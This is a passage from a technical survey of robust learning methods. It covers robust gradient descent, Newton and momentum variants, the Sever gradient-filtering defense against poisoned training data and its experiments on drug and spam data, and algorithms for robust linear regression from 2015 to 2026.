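Prasad and colleagues suggest a tournament among the models fitted with different values of ε. For each pair of models, they take the set of outcomes to which the first assigns a higher probability density than the second. Each model predicts how often outcomes in this set should occur, and the model whose prediction is closer to the frequency observed in held-out data wins. The overall winner is the model with the fewest losses. For example, two candidates might be Gaussians with variance 1 and means 0 and 1. The first has the higher density below 0.5, and it predicts that 69 percent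 of outcomes will fall there, while the second predicts 31 percent. If 67 percent of the held-out values fall there, the first wins. Corrupting 1 percent of the held-out values, however extremely, can change the observed frequency by at most one percentage point.

In synthetic tests, the tournament performed about as well as using the true ε. It requires models that assign probabilities to outcomes, and its guarantee concerns the distance between distributions. The guarantee extends to the parameters only if similar distributions have similar parameters.

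The amount of computation per step is the hardest of these problems to dismiss. An ordinary average of n gradients takes about nd operations. Ioannou, Pydi and Loh (2023), in *Robust empirical risk minimization via Newton's method*, put the principal component computations in the Huber estimator at about d³, up to logarithmic factors. Forming the covariance matrix takes roughly another nd², which exceeds d³ when n is larger than d. A model with a million parameters would have a covariance matrix with a trillion entries, about four terabytes at four bytes each. Switching to the spectral filter relieves part of the problem, because it needs only the top eigenvector, which can be computed without storing the matrix.

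In linear regression with uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, w* equals E[yx], so it can be estimated with a single robust mean of the vectors yx. But for Gaussian inputs and noise of variance 1, Prasad and colleagues calculate that the variance of these vectors reaches 1 + 2‖w*‖² in the worst direction, so the error of the estimate grows with the length of w*.

This one-shot estimate is the first step of robust gradient descent from w = 0 with η = 1, since the per-example gradient at zero is −yx. Later steps start closer to w*, where the gradients vary less. If the estimator's error is a tenth of the gradients' largest standard deviation and ‖w*‖ = 10, the distance to w* is at most 1.42 after the first step, 0.22 after the second and 0.105 after the third.

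### Newton steps and momentum

In 2018 Prasad and colleagues left open whether faster optimization methods could replace gradient descent. They warned that a method's stability when gradients are inexact would matter more than its speed when they are exact. Two later papers partly answer the question.

Newton's method uses the Hessian, the d × d matrix of second derivatives, to account for the different curvatures of the risk. It replaces w by w − H⁻¹g, where g and H are the gradient and Hessian at w, which avoids the slow progress of gradient descent along a narrow valley. Ioannou and colleagues estimate both g and H robustly. For the Hessian, they flatten each example's matrix into a vector with d² entries and apply the same Huber estimator. They shorten each step until a robust estimate of the loss falls sufficiently.

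The analysis has two phases. Far from w*, each step lowers the risk by at least a fixed amount. Once the gradient is small, the method takes full steps, and the part of the error bound that depends on the starting point is proportional to (1/2)^(2^t). Over the first four steps, that factor is 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and 1/65,536, while four steps of gradient descent at ρ = 0.6 leave 13 percent of the initial distance. The second phase takes on the order of log log(1/ε) steps to reach the error floor set by contamination, compared with log(1/ε) for robust gradient descent.

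The gain is modest in well-conditioned problems because the floor is high. At ε = 0.01, with base-2 logarithms, the two expressions are 2.7 and 6.6. Newton's method helps more when κ is large and gradient descent needs hundreds of steps.

Each Newton step takes far more computation, however. Applied to vectors with d² entries, the estimator takes about d⁶ operations. At d = 100 that is a trillion, compared with about a million for a robust gradient. The guaranteed error also rises to order d√(ε log d), though the extra factor d disappears under additional assumptions on the inputs, for example that any four of their coordinates are independent. In simulations with 10 parameters, 1000 examples and 10 to 30 percent contamination, the error fell faster per step with Newton's method than with gradient descent, but this comparison ignores the time each step takes.

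Ioannou and colleagues also propose a version that never estimates the Hessian. It approximates the product of the Hessian and a vector by taking the difference between robust gradients at two nearby points and dividing by the spacing h between them. The division increases the gradient error from about √ε to √ε/h, and the spacing itself adds an error of about h. Choosing h = ε^(1/4) balances the two, and the conjectured final error is also of order ε^(1/4). At ε = 0.01 that is about 0.32, compared with 0.1 for an error of order √ε. Nobody has proved this conjecture, because how such errors accumulate in the underlying conjugate gradient method is a long-standing open problem.

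Momentum is a less computationally demanding way to accelerate descent. In Nesterov's version, each step first continues a little in the direction of the previous one and computes the gradient there. Marchis and Loh (2025), in *On the Benefits of Accelerated Optimization in Robust and Private Estimation*, show that for strongly convex risks, momentum changes the number of steps only by a constant factor and leaves the statistical rate the same. Descent already converges exponentially without it. The constant factor depends on κ, though. In the classical theory with exact gradients, momentum reduces the number of steps from order κ to order √κ, which is ten times fewer at κ = 100.

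Marchis and Loh find that acceleration has a larger effect on the Frank–Wolfe method, which keeps w inside a bounded set by moving it toward the point of the set farthest in the direction of the negative gradient. For linear regression with heavy-tailed data and a median-of-means gradient estimator, acceleration improves the error from order n^(−1/6) to n^(−1/5), ignoring logarithmic factors. The error improves because the accelerated method needs fewer steps for large n, so each gradient estimate can use more of the data.

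With a million examples, the two rates are 0.10 and 0.063. Robust gradient descent achieves n^(−1/2), or 0.001, on the same kind of problem when the number of parameters is fixed, so accelerating Frank–Wolfe helps only someone who has another reason to use it. The accelerated version also requires a ball whose radius is smaller than ‖w*‖ by an amount of order n^(−1/5), so choosing the radius requires knowing ‖w*‖ fairly precisely in advance.

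## Sever: filtering per-example gradients, 2018 to 2019

In March 2018, a month after Prasad and colleagues released robust gradient descent, Diakonikolas and colleagues released Sever, which they published at a machine-learning conference in 2019. Sever avoids most of the computation needed to make a robust estimate at every step. It first runs an ordinary training program to completion on the corrupt data, then inspects the per-example gradients at the fitted parameters, deletes suspicious examples and trains again.

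### One round of the algorithm

The user supplies the training set, the bound σ on the scatter of clean gradients, and a learner, which can be any program that finds an approximate critical point of the average loss, such as stochastic gradient descent or a formula for least squares. Let S be the set of examples still in use, initially all n examples.

1. Train on S and call the result w.
2. Compute the gradient gᵢ of the loss on each example in S at w, and subtract the average gradient ḡ from each. The centered gradients are the rows of a matrix with d columns.
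3. Find the top right singular vector v of this matrix, the direction of length 1 along which the gradients vary most.
4. Give each example the outlier score τᵢ = (v·(gᵢ − ḡ))².
5. If the average score is at most a constant times σ², stop and return w.
6. Otherwise draw a threshold T uniformly between 0 and the largest score, delete every example whose score is at least T, and go back to step 1.

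The average score in step 5 is the variance of the gradients along v. (The printed pseudocode compares the sum of the scores with a multiple of σ, but for the argument to hold, it should compare the average with a multiple of σ². The constant in the proof is then 12.) Step 6 deletes each example with probability proportional to its score, which applies the 2017 spectral filter's rule to gradients.

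With squared loss, the earlier example of 99 clean points at x = 1, y = 2 and one corrupt point at x = 1000, y = 0 gives a slope of about 0.0002. As with the Huber loss, the corrupt point has a much smaller loss than the clean points but a much larger gradient. Each clean gradient is about −2 and the corrupt one is 198, so the scores are 4 and about 39,200. With σ = 1, the average score of 396 is far above 12σ², so the filter removes points whose scores exceed a random threshold. About once in 9,800 draws, the threshold is low enough to delete the clean points too. Otherwise the filter deletes only the corrupt point, retraining gives a slope of 2, and Sever stops because every gradient is zero.

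The corrupt gradient has to be large here because training has finished. The gradients at a critical point average to zero unless w lies on the edge of the permitted set. Suppose outliers make up a share ε of S and have pulled w to a point where the clean gradients average to h. The outliers' gradients must cancel h, so their average is (1 − ε)/ε times as long as h, or 99 times at ε = 0.01. The variance along h is then at least 99‖h‖². If the average score is no more than 12σ², ‖h‖ is at most about 0.35σ, so outliers with low scores have little effect on the fit.

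### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem assumes that at least (1 − ε)n of the examples are good. At every permitted w, the variance of their gradients must be at most σ² in every direction, and their average gradient must lie within σ√ε of the population gradient ∇R(w). The learner has an error γ of its own: it returns a point from which no permitted move lowers the average training loss at a rate above γ. Under these conditions, Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that with probability at least 9/10 Sever returns an approximate critical point of the clean risk R, with error at most

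γ + O(σ√ε),

where O(σ√ε) stands for a constant multiple of σ√ε. The bound doesn't depend on the dimension d, and R need not be convex.

The learner has to achieve the error γ on corrupt data too, which can be difficult. In the example above, the corrupt point raises the average curvature from 1 to about 10,000. Gradient descent would then diverge with a step size above 0.0002, although any step size below 2 works on the clean data. Solving the least-squares equations directly avoids the problem.

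For convex risks the theorem has two corollaries. Let θ be the total error γ + O(σ√ε). As with any small gradient of a convex risk, the excess risk is at most θ times the distance to the optimum w*. If the permitted parameters lie in a ball of radius r, the excess risk is of order

(γ + σ√ε)r.

If R is strongly convex with smallest curvature m, w lies within θ/m of w*, and the excess risk is at most θ²/(2m), which is of order

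(γ² + εσ²)/m.

Ignoring constants, if σ = 1, ε = 0.01 and the learner is perfect, the first expression equals 1 when r = 10, and the second equals 0.01 when m = 1.

In linear regression, no small σ bounds the scatter of the gradients everywhere, because the scatter grows as w moves away from w*. An extended version of the theorem allows the bound to grow too, as σ₀ + σ₁‖w − w*‖. One run of Sever then gives a smaller ball around its output that contains w*, and the next run searches only that ball. Repeating this reduces the distance from the output to w* to order (γ + σ₀√ε)/m, if m exceeds a constant times σ₁√ε. Robust gradient descent has a similar requirement, α < m. For linear regression, the resulting parameter error is of order √ε. Logistic and hinge losses need a separate argument, which gives a weaker rate.

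### Why the filter makes progress

In each round, Sever deletes on average at least as many bad examples as good ones. As in the 2017 filter, a group's expected number of deletions is proportional to its total score, so this holds whenever the bad examples have the larger total.

Let s be the distance along v between the average gradient of all remaining examples and the average gradient of the good ones. As long as two thirds of the data remain, the good gradients have a variance of at most 2σ² along v, and their average score is at most 2σ² + s². If s is at most 2σ, this average is at most 6σ². The filter acts only when the average score of all remaining examples exceeds 12σ², so the good examples account for less than half of the total score.

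If s is larger than 2σ and there are nine good examples for every bad one, the bad average must lie 9s from the overall average, on the opposite side from the good average, to produce the shift. Each bad example then contributes at least 81s² on average, while nine good ones together contribute at most 13.5s².

The proof tracks the number of mistakes, which is the number of bad examples still in S plus the number of good examples already deleted. This number starts at εn or less and does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever exceeds 10εn is at most 1/10, which gives the 9/10 in the theorem. If it never exceeds 10εn, Sever deletes at most 11εn examples, of which at most 10εn are good. The proof also requires two thirds of the data to remain, so with these constants it covers contamination only up to about 3 percent.

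When the filter stops, the variance along every direction is at most 12σ². As in mean estimation, this bound implies that the remaining bad examples can shift the average gradient by at most order σ√ε, and that deleting good examples can shift it by at most the same order. The learner has already brought the observed average gradient to within γ of zero, so the true gradient at w must also be small. Many outliers may remain in the data, as the proof shows only that they have little effect on the average gradient at the w that Sever returns.

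### Filtering after training or at every step

Diakonikolas and colleagues also analyze a more direct alternative, which runs the spectral filter at every step of gradient descent, starting from the full data set each time. Its guarantee has the same order, but it was slower in practice. Every robust step processes all n gradients, whereas an ordinary stochastic step uses one minibatch. With a million examples and batches of 100, that is 10,000 times as many gradients per step. They also tried keeping the deletions from one step to the next, and found that only a few filter calls removed anything.

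Training first also lets users keep their existing software. Diakonikolas and colleagues used a commercial optimizer for one of their models, which would have been difficult if every internal step needed a robust gradient.

Sever has to retrain the model in every round of filtering. Each round deletes at least one example, but this guarantees only that there are at most n rounds. According to *Lecture 17* (2025), from a University of Washington course by Sever's co-author Jerry Li, a number of rounds proportional to d is enough after some preprocessing, and a few usually suffice in practice. The theoretical number is useless for a model with a million parameters. As far as Li knew in 2025, it was still an open question whether the number of training runs could grow only as a power of log d. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* had already listed reducing the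 number of training runs as an open problem in 2019.

Permanent deletion also requires a stronger statistical assumption. An example that Sever deletes because of its gradient at one w is missing at every later w, so the proof needs a single set of good examples that works for all permitted parameters. Filtering from scratch at every step needs only some good set at each w, and the sets may differ. For example, if each clean example has an extreme gradient in a different small region of the parameter space, only a few are extreme at any given w, but no large set of them behaves well everywhere.

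Gao, Lowy and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Rates for Robust Stochastic Convex Optimization*, calculated what this requirement means for the sample size. They found an error in Sever's general sample-size result and corrected it, up to logarithmic factors, to

dB²/(εσ²) + dB⁴/σ⁴,

where B is the greatest distance a clean gradient can have from the mean. If d = 1000 and the gradients have variance 1 in every direction, B is at least √1000, and at ε = 0.01 the formula asks for 1.1 billion examples. If clean gradients can be arbitrarily large, B is infinite and the formula gives no guarantee at all. The original paper handles regression and classification with separate arguments partly for this reason.

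Gao and colleagues go back to a robust gradient at every step, but compute it at the nearest point of a fixed, fine grid of parameters. Good sets then need to exist only at the grid points, and the rest follows if the population risk is smooth. For a convex risk on a set of diameter D, the excess risk is of order

Dσ(√ε + √(d/n)),

up to logarithmic factors, and they prove that no algorithm can do better. The first term dominates once n reaches about d/ε, or 100,000 in the same case. Both figures are upper bounds from proofs, so Sever may need far fewer examples than its formula suggests. The University of Washington notes describe the difference between the two conditions as barely noticeable in practice.

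### Random and fixed removal

The random threshold is needed because the theorem assumes only a bound on the variance of the clean gradients. If their tails were known to be Gaussian, one could calculate how many clean scores to expect above any level and set a fixed threshold where the observed count is far higher. A variance bound does not allow this calculation, and Diakonikolas and Kane note in their survey that deterministic filtering seems to fall short of the optimal error in this setting.

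Other ways of using the scores have similar guarantees. Deleting each example independently, with the same probability as under the single threshold, makes the chance of failure exponentially small in εn. Lowering the weights of examples in proportion to their scores removes the randomness, but it can take as many as εn rounds. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* nevertheless argues for the single threshold on the grounds that the expected number of mistakes cannot grow, so any chance of an unusually bad run must come with a chance of an unusually good one.

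In the experiments, Diakonikolas and colleagues instead deleted a fixed share p of the examples, those with the highest scores, in each of a fixed number of rounds. This rule doesn't require σ, but it does require choosing p and the number of rounds, and they based p on the true contamination. It also deletes examples from clean data. The theorem doesn't cover this version, so the experiments test the outlier score more than the guarantee.

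### Regression on drug data

The first experiments used ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large parameters. The real data came from ChEMBL, a database for drug discovery, and the task was to predict protein activity from 410 features, with 3,084 training examples and 1,000 test examples. Diakonikolas and colleagues added outliers that pulled the parameters toward zero, so that the model would always predict 0, and tuned the outliers to evade the rival defenses.

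Four of those baselines ran the same loop as Sever but scored each example by a different quantity, either the distance of the input from the mean, the loss, the length of the gradient, or the length of the centered gradient. The other two were RANSAC and no defense. RANSAC had an unfair advantage because its reported test error was the best among all its random fits.

All the filters ran for four rounds and deleted a fraction ε/2 of the examples in each round, so in total they deleted about twice as many examples as the attack had added. Even a filter that caught every outlier would therefore have deleted about as many clean examples as outliers.

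| Drug data | Mean squared test error |
|---|---|
| No outliers | 1.23 |
| Sever, 10% outliers | 1.42 |
| Baselines, 10% outliers | 1.51 to 2.33 |

The outliers raised the error by 0.19 with Sever and by at least 0.28 with every baseline. Sever's advantage was clear, though small over the best baseline, and appeared only above about 5.5 percent contamination. On synthetic data with 500 features and 5,000 training examples, it appeared at about 1.5 percent.

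Most baselines did worse than no defense because they deleted mainly good data, which increased the share of outliers. Those baselines gave the outliers scores within the range of clean scores, while Sever's scores placed them clearly in the tail. The gradient-length baselines failed for the same reason as norm pruning in mean estimation.

When only a few outliers were added to the drug data, every method did better than ordinary training did on the unmodified data. Diakonikolas and colleagues attribute this to a few natural outliers in the original data, which all the filters found. They also tuned the attack against Sever, and the error on the drug data stayed fairly small. Tuning two settings of one kind of attack is a weaker test than designing an attack from scratch around the filter.

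### Spam, and outliers with zero gradient

The second set of experiments used support vector machines, which are linear classifiers with labels y = 1 or −1 and the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y(w·x)). The real-world task was spam detection on emails from the Enron corporation, with 4,137 training emails, 1,035 test emails and 5,116 features. The outliers came from a poisoning algorithm by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang already known to defeat common outlier detectors. Diakonikolas and colleagues varied its settings to produce 96 attacks.

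One class of emails was much smaller than the other, so Sever centered and filtered the gradients separately for each class. It deleted enough from each class to remove all the outliers even if the attacker had put them all in the smaller one.

With 1 percent outliers, about 41 planted emails, Sever's worst test error over all the attacks was 7.34 percent (76 misclassified emails). The baselines' worst errors ranged from 13.43 to 20.48 percent (139 to 212 emails), and the error without outliers was 3 percent (31 emails). Even with Sever, the planted emails more than doubled the error.

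At 3 percent outliers, Sever's worst error rose to 13.53 percent. The error was at most 7 percent on 42 of 48 attacks but much higher on the other six because of the gradient of the hinge loss, which is −yx when y(w·x) is below 1 and zero otherwise. An outlier that the current model classifies correctly with a margin of at least 1 has zero loss and zero gradient, so it doesn't affect the current fit and gets a low score.

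Suppose an attacker plants two groups of emails, and the first pulls the boundary between spam and legitimate mail so far that the second falls on the correct side. The first round of filtering finds only the first group. Once those emails are removed, the boundary moves back, and the second group is misclassified and begins to pull on it. Its gradients are now large, so the next round can detect it, but a defense that stops too early returns a model that the second group has distorted.

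In these experiments Sever ran for two rounds. When Diakonikolas and colleagues allowed a third, with a smaller share deleted in each, the error on all six attacks fell to at most 7.4 percent. They chose the extra round after seeing which attacks succeeded, and they did not search for new attacks against three rounds. The version in the theorem continues for as long as the average score stays too high, rather than for a fixed number of rounds.

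The contrast with loss filtering was sharper on synthetic data. The error without outliers was 5.8 percent. At 1.5 percent contamination, the worst attack against loss filtering raised its error above 30 percent, while Sever's error under that attack stayed close to 5.8 percent. The worst of 56 attacks against Sever raised its error to 9.05 percent.

### Neural networks and the stated limits

Since the first version of their paper, Diakonikolas and colleagues have listed neural networks among the models that Sever can handle. Their experiments cover only ridge regression and support vector machines, as do the evaluation folders in their published code. The theorem allows nonconvex losses, but the good examples must satisfy its conditions at every permitted setting of the network's weights, and even then it guarantees only an approximate critical point. The size of the gradient matrix is another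 obstacle. The matrix has 21 million entries for the Enron data, and would have 414 billion for a network with 100 million parameters and the same number of examples.

Diakonikolas and colleagues name three limits of Sever. One is that it relies on the clean gradients having a small top singular value, whereas real data often have a few large singular values and many small ones. If the clean variance is 100 in one direction and 1 in all the others, σ² has to be 100. The filter then tolerates a variance of up to 1,200 in every direction, including those where anything above 12 should be suspicious.

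The second limit is that the error depends on √ε. A dependence closer to ε would be better, but Sever can be no more accurate than the mean estimator it uses, and the better estimators known at the time required either strong assumptions about the clean data or optimization that took a great deal of computation.

Sever works best when the features have small covariance and predict the response well, for example when many nearly independent features each carry part of the signal. A neural network might learn such features, but an attacker could corrupt that training too. The Sever paper suggests learning the features on a data set known to be clean and reusing them for other data from the same field.

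## Linear regression with corrupted covariates and responses, 2015 to 2026

Linear regression has the most detailed theory of any model in this field, and its guarantees depend on which part of an example the adversary can change. Fairly simple methods work if all the inputs (covariates) are clean. Bhatia, Jain and Kar (2015) proved in *Robust Regression via Hard Thresholding* that their algorithm TORRENT can recover the true parameters w* exactly under mild conditions on the inputs, even when an adversary corrupts a constant fraction of the responses.

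TORRENT alternates between fitting ordinary least squares to an active set of examples and replacing that set with the (1 − ε)n examples that have the smallest absolute residuals. Suppose 100 examples have x = 1, with y = 2 for 90 of them and y = −98 for the other ten. Least squares on all of them gives a slope of −8, which leaves residuals of 10 on the clean examples and −90 on the corrupt ones. The next active set therefore contains exactly the clean examples, and the second fit gives a slope of 2. Exact recovery is possible because this model has no noise apart from the corruption. In a test with 50,000 parameters and about 40 percent of the responses corrupt, a variant of TORRENT was more than 20 times faster than the best competing solver.

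An adversary who must choose the corruptions without seeing the data is weaker still. *Adaptive Hard Thresholding for Near-optimal Consistent Robust Regression* (Suggala, Bhatia and colleagues, 2019) gives a nearly linear-time method whose error against this adversary goes to zero as the sample grows, even if almost all the responses are corrupt. Because the corruption is independent of x, it acts like very bad noise and cannot systematically pull the fit in one direction. Under strong contamination, some error that depends on ε remains however large the sample is.

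### What corrupt inputs do to TORRENT

Prasad and colleagues tested several methods on synthetic data in which 10 percent of the examples were outliers. The clean inputs were independent with variance 1, and all d true parameters were 1. Each outlier had inputs with variance d² and a response of 0.

A calculation for d = 100, where the sample had 100,000 examples, shows why TORRENT fails. The clean examples contribute 0.9 to the average square of each input, and the outliers contribute 0.1 × 10,000 = 1000. Least squares therefore gives coefficients of about 0.0009 instead of 1. With these coefficients, a typical residual is about 10 for a clean example and 0.9 for an outlier. TORRENT then discards the 10,000 examples with the largest residuals, almost all of them clean, and refits to a set that still contains the outliers.

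Ordinary least squares, Huber regression, RANSAC and the one-shot estimate based on the mean of yx also got worse as d grew. The error of robust gradient descent stayed near 0.1 as d grew, and it increased in proportion to ε, which is better than the √ε in the theorem. But these outliers were d times as long as clean inputs, so even norm pruning would have found them. The test is therefore stronger evidence of a weakness in TORRENT than of the strength of robust gradients.

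### The scatter of the gradients

With squared loss, the per-example gradient (x·Δ)x − ux, where Δ = w − w* and u is the noise in the responses, scatters less as w approaches w*. Its exact covariance shows how much this helps. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the clean inputs, with smallest and largest eigenvalues m and L, and let u have standard deviation s. The mean gradient is then ΣΔ. Diakonikolas and colleagues calculate the covariance in the appendix to the Sever paper. Apart from a factor of 4, because they do not halve the squared error, it is

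E[(x·Δ)² xxᵀ] + s²Σ − ΣΔΔᵀΣ.

For Gaussian inputs this simplifies to

(ΔᵀΣΔ + s²)Σ + ΣΔΔᵀΣ.

The quantity ΔᵀΣΔ is the mean squared difference between the predictions of w and w*. The covariance therefore shrinks as the predictions improve, until only the noise term s²Σ remains.

### Why the condition number limits ε

For linear regression, the convergence theorem for robust gradient descent requires ε to be at most about 1/κ², where κ = L/m. A more careful analysis relaxes this limit to about 1/κ. Both limits omit constants and logarithmic factors.

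Write g for the gradient estimate and e for its error. With step size 1/L, the upper bound on the curvature gives

R(w − g/L) ≤ R(w) − (‖∇R(w)‖² − ‖e‖²)/(2L),

so the risk falls whenever the error is shorter than the gradient. Without noise, the earlier variance bound allows an error of about √ε·L‖Δ‖, while the true gradient may be as short as m‖Δ‖. Their ratio can reach √ε·κ, so progress is certain only if ε is below 1/κ². Adil, Błasiok and colleagues (2026), in *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples*, trace the restriction on earlier gradient methods to this comparison.

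The comparison combines two worst cases that cannot occur together. The gradient is short relative to Δ when Δ points in a direction where the inputs vary little. But then x·Δ is usually small as well, so the gradients scatter less than L‖Δ‖ suggests. To take account of this, measure Δ by its effect on predictions,

‖Δ‖_Σ = √(ΔᵀΣΔ),

which statisticians call the Mahalanobis norm. The covariance formula limits the standard deviation of the gradients to about √L·‖Δ‖_Σ, and the true gradient is at least √m·‖Δ‖_Σ long. The ratio of error to gradient is now at most √(εκ), and progress requires only that ε be below 1/κ.

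If two uncorrelated inputs have variances 1 and 0.1, so that κ = 10, and Δ = (0, 1), the true gradient is (0, 0.1). At ε = 0.01, the first analysis allows an error of √0.01 × 1 = 0.1, which is as long as the gradient itself, so it guarantees nothing. The covariance formula gives variances of 0.1 and 0.02 for the gradient's two coordinates. The largest standard deviation is therefore 0.32, which lowers the error bound to 0.032, a third of the gradient's length. This second bound reaches the gradient's length only at ε = 0.1.

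With noise, when ε is well below its limits, the remaining prediction error ‖Δ‖_Σ is of order sκ√ε in the first analysis and s√(κε) in the second. For κ = 10 and ε = 0.001, these are 0.32s and 0.1s, ignoring constant factors.

### Algorithms from 2018 to 2025

Sever's guarantee for regression requires about d⁵/ε² examples, or 10¹⁹ for d = 1000 and ε = 0.01. The proof requires the fraction of clean inputs beyond any threshold, in any direction, to be within ε/d² of the population fraction. A general sampling theorem guarantees this with d/(ε/d²)² = d⁵/ε² examples. This requirement is due more to the proof technique than to the algorithm, since Sever performed well in regression tests with only a few thousand examples.

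Klivans, Kothari and Meka (2018) reduced the number of examples required to about d²/ε² with the sum-of-squares method, which expresses the search for a plausible clean subset as polynomial constraints and solves a semidefinite relaxation of them. The running time is polynomial but usually far too long for large data sets. Bakshi and Prasad (2021) used the same method to improve the error from s√ε to sε^(3/4). For Gaussian inputs, Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart (2019) had already reached sε log(1/ε) with spectral filtering, which is close to the best possible error, of order sε. Gao (2020) attained that best error with d/ε² examples, but in exponential time.

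Pensia, Jog and Loh (2020) use a simpler method. They filter the inputs without looking at the responses, then run Huber regression or another classical method on the remaining examples. Clipping residuals fails when an example can have huge inputs, so the filter removes such examples first. According to *RobustLDS* (2026), the analysis assumes inputs with identity covariance and bounded fourth moments. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists the method among the polynomial-time algorithms that nearly reach the optimal rate for Gaussian inputs with identity covariance.

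Cherapanamjeri and co-authors (2020) ran robust gradient descent in time nearly proportional to the size of the data, at least for small κ and fixed ε. Jambulapati, Li, Schramm and Tian (2021) made the method faster. They also gave a second algorithm, analyzed in the Mahalanobis norm, that requires only ε < 1/κ but needs about d² examples.

Anderson, Bakshi and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Optimal Private Regression in Polynomial Time*, returned to sums of squares. Earlier sum-of-squares methods needed more than polynomial time to reach the near-optimal error, even for Gaussian inputs. The obstacle was certifying resilience, the property that no small part of a clean sample can shift its averages much. Other researchers had suspected that the sum-of-squares method could not do this. Anderson and colleagues found that they needed resilience only for the subsets of actual examples that the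 program selects. For robustness alone, the resulting rate only matches that of 2019. The advance is that the algorithm can also be made differentially private, so that changing one person's record hardly affects the distribution of its output.

The table gives rates for Gaussian inputs, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. Most of the rates come from Adil and colleagues' compilation. The errors are in the Mahalanobis norm. Sever's entry assumes L = 1.

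| Work | Examples | At d = 1000, ε = 0.01 | Running time | Error | Limit on ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sever, 2018 | d⁵/ε² | 10¹⁹ | repeated training | κ(s√ε + ε) | 1/κ² |
| Klivans, Kothari and Meka, 2018 | d²/ε² | 10¹⁰ | polynomial | s√ε | constant |
| Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart, 2019, Σ = identity | d/ε² | 10⁷ | polynomial | sε log(1/ε) | constant |
| The same, Σ unknown | d²/ε² | 10¹⁰ | polynomial | sε log(1/ε) | constant |
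| Cherapanamjeri and co-authors, 2020 | d/ε | 10⁵ | ndκ/ε⁶ | sκ√ε | 1/κ² |
| Bakshi and Prasad, 2021 | d²/ε² | 10¹⁰ | polynomial | sε^(3/4) | constant |
| Jambulapati and co-authors, 2021, first algorithm | d/ε | 10⁵ | nd√κ | sκ√ε | 1/κ² |
| The same, second algorithm | d²/ε³ + d/ε⁴ | 10¹² | nd√κ/ε | s√(κε) | 1/κ |
| Anderson and colleagues, 2025 | d²/ε² | 10¹⁰ | polynomial | sε log(1/ε) | constant |
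| Adil and colleagues, 2026 | d/ε⁴ | 10¹¹ | nd√κ/ε | s√(κε) | 1/κ |

### The cost of an unknown covariance

The methods whose error does not depend on κ can, in effect, rescale the inputs. If one input has variance 1 and another 0.1, dividing the second by √0.1 brings κ down from 10 to 1. In general, rescaling requires an estimate of Σ whose error in every direction is small relative to the variance there. On clean Gaussian data, a number of examples proportional to d is enough, but with a constant share of corrupt examples, the efficient methods need about d².

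Rescaling needs fewer examples when ε is small. Adil and colleagues cite a 2025 covariance estimator by Diakonikolas, Hopkins, Pensia and Tiegel that needs about ε²d² + d examples, ignoring a small extra power of d. At d = 1000 and ε = 0.01 the first term is only 100, so rescaling should require little more than d examples. The first term is larger than the second only when ε exceeds 1/√d, which is 3.2 percent here.

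Regression is harder when the covariance Σ is unknown, even if Σ is well-conditioned. When Σ is the identity, about d/ε² examples give an error near sε. When Σ is known only to lie between half the identity and the identity, Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart found evidence that efficient algorithms need about d² examples to do better than √ε.

### The 2026 algorithm

Jambulapati and co-authors asked whether a fast algorithm can achieve error s√(κε) under the milder limit ε < 1/κ without needing d² examples. In May 2026, Adil and colleagues proved that one can when the inputs are Gaussian with unknown covariance and the noise has mean zero and a fourth moment of order s⁴. With about d/ε⁴ examples, their algorithm achieves error of order s√(κε) with probability at least 9/10 under strong contamination. It runs in time nd√κ/ε, or about 316 passes over the data at κ = 10 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants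 and logarithms.

Adil and colleagues use the second algorithm from 2021, which alternates between fitting the model and filtering outliers, much as Sever does, but they improve its analysis. The filter is safe only if the clean gradients have bounded scatter at every w that a fit might return. Specifically, for every direction u, there must be an ε² share of the clean examples whose removal leaves the average of (x·u)²xxᵀ over the rest with no eigenvalue above a constant times L‖u‖_Σ².

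The proof covers all directions with a grid of roughly e^d of them, so the failure probability for each must be below e^(−d). The 2021 analysis used a general inequality for random matrices that gives a failure probability of about e^(−n/d), which is small enough only when n reaches d². For Gaussian inputs, Adil and colleagues split any second direction into a part along u and a part uncorrelated with it. Uncorrelated Gaussian variables are independent, which lowers the failure probability to about e^(−n), apart from factors that depend on ε, so a sample size proportional to d is enough.

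The new bound on the number of examples rises steeply as ε falls. It is smaller than d²/ε² only when d exceeds 1/ε², which is 10,000 at ε = 0.01. At the same ε with d = 1000, it is ten times larger. If ε is below 1/κ², the older gradient methods need only d/ε examples, though their error is larger by a factor of √κ. The new result is most useful for high-dimensional data when the corrupted share is between 1/κ² and 1/κ.

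### What evidence of hardness means

No one has proved that every fast algorithm needs so many examples. *Algorithms for adaptive and heteroskedastic linear regression at the computational threshold* (2026) remarks that a gap between what is possible in principle and what known algorithms achieve may reflect only "researchers' ignorance and/or laziness". Theorists therefore prove lower bounds for broad classes of algorithms.

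A statistical-query algorithm submits functions with values between 0 and 1 and receives their approximate means, without access to individual examples. The error in each mean is about what one would expect from a sample of m examples. If the true mean is 0.5 and m = 10,000, the answer may be off by 0.005. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination*, explain that the number of queries stands for running time and m for sample size. Algorithms that work with averages, such as gradient descent, usually fit this description. Low-degree bounds apply to a different class of algorithms, which tell two distributions apart using the value of a polynomial of the data, typically of degree about log n. This class includes many spectral methods.

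Neither kind of bound rules out every fast algorithm. The standard exception is learning which bits enter a parity check. No efficient statistical-query algorithm can do this, but Gaussian elimination does it easily.

The 2025 paper applies the first kind of bound to regression where the responses have no ordinary noise, but only a share q of them are clean and the rest contain errors independent of x. In principle about d/q examples are enough, but the best known efficient algorithms use d/q², and the lower bound for efficient statistical-query algorithms is √d/q². At d = 1000 and q = 0.01, these are 100,000, 10 million and about 316,000 examples, respectively. The lower bound therefore matches the algorithms' dependence on q but leaves a gap of a factor of √d.

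For corrupt inputs with εκ below a constant, Adil and colleagues prove that a statistical-query algorithm with an error well below √(κε) must make exponentially many queries or use at least one query that needs about

d²/(√κ·e^(O(1/ε)))

examples. This suggests that their own error is the best that a fast method can reach with fewer than about d² examples. The exponential factor restricts the evidence to very large d, however. Even if the constant in the exponent is 1, the factor is about 10⁴³ at ε = 0.01.

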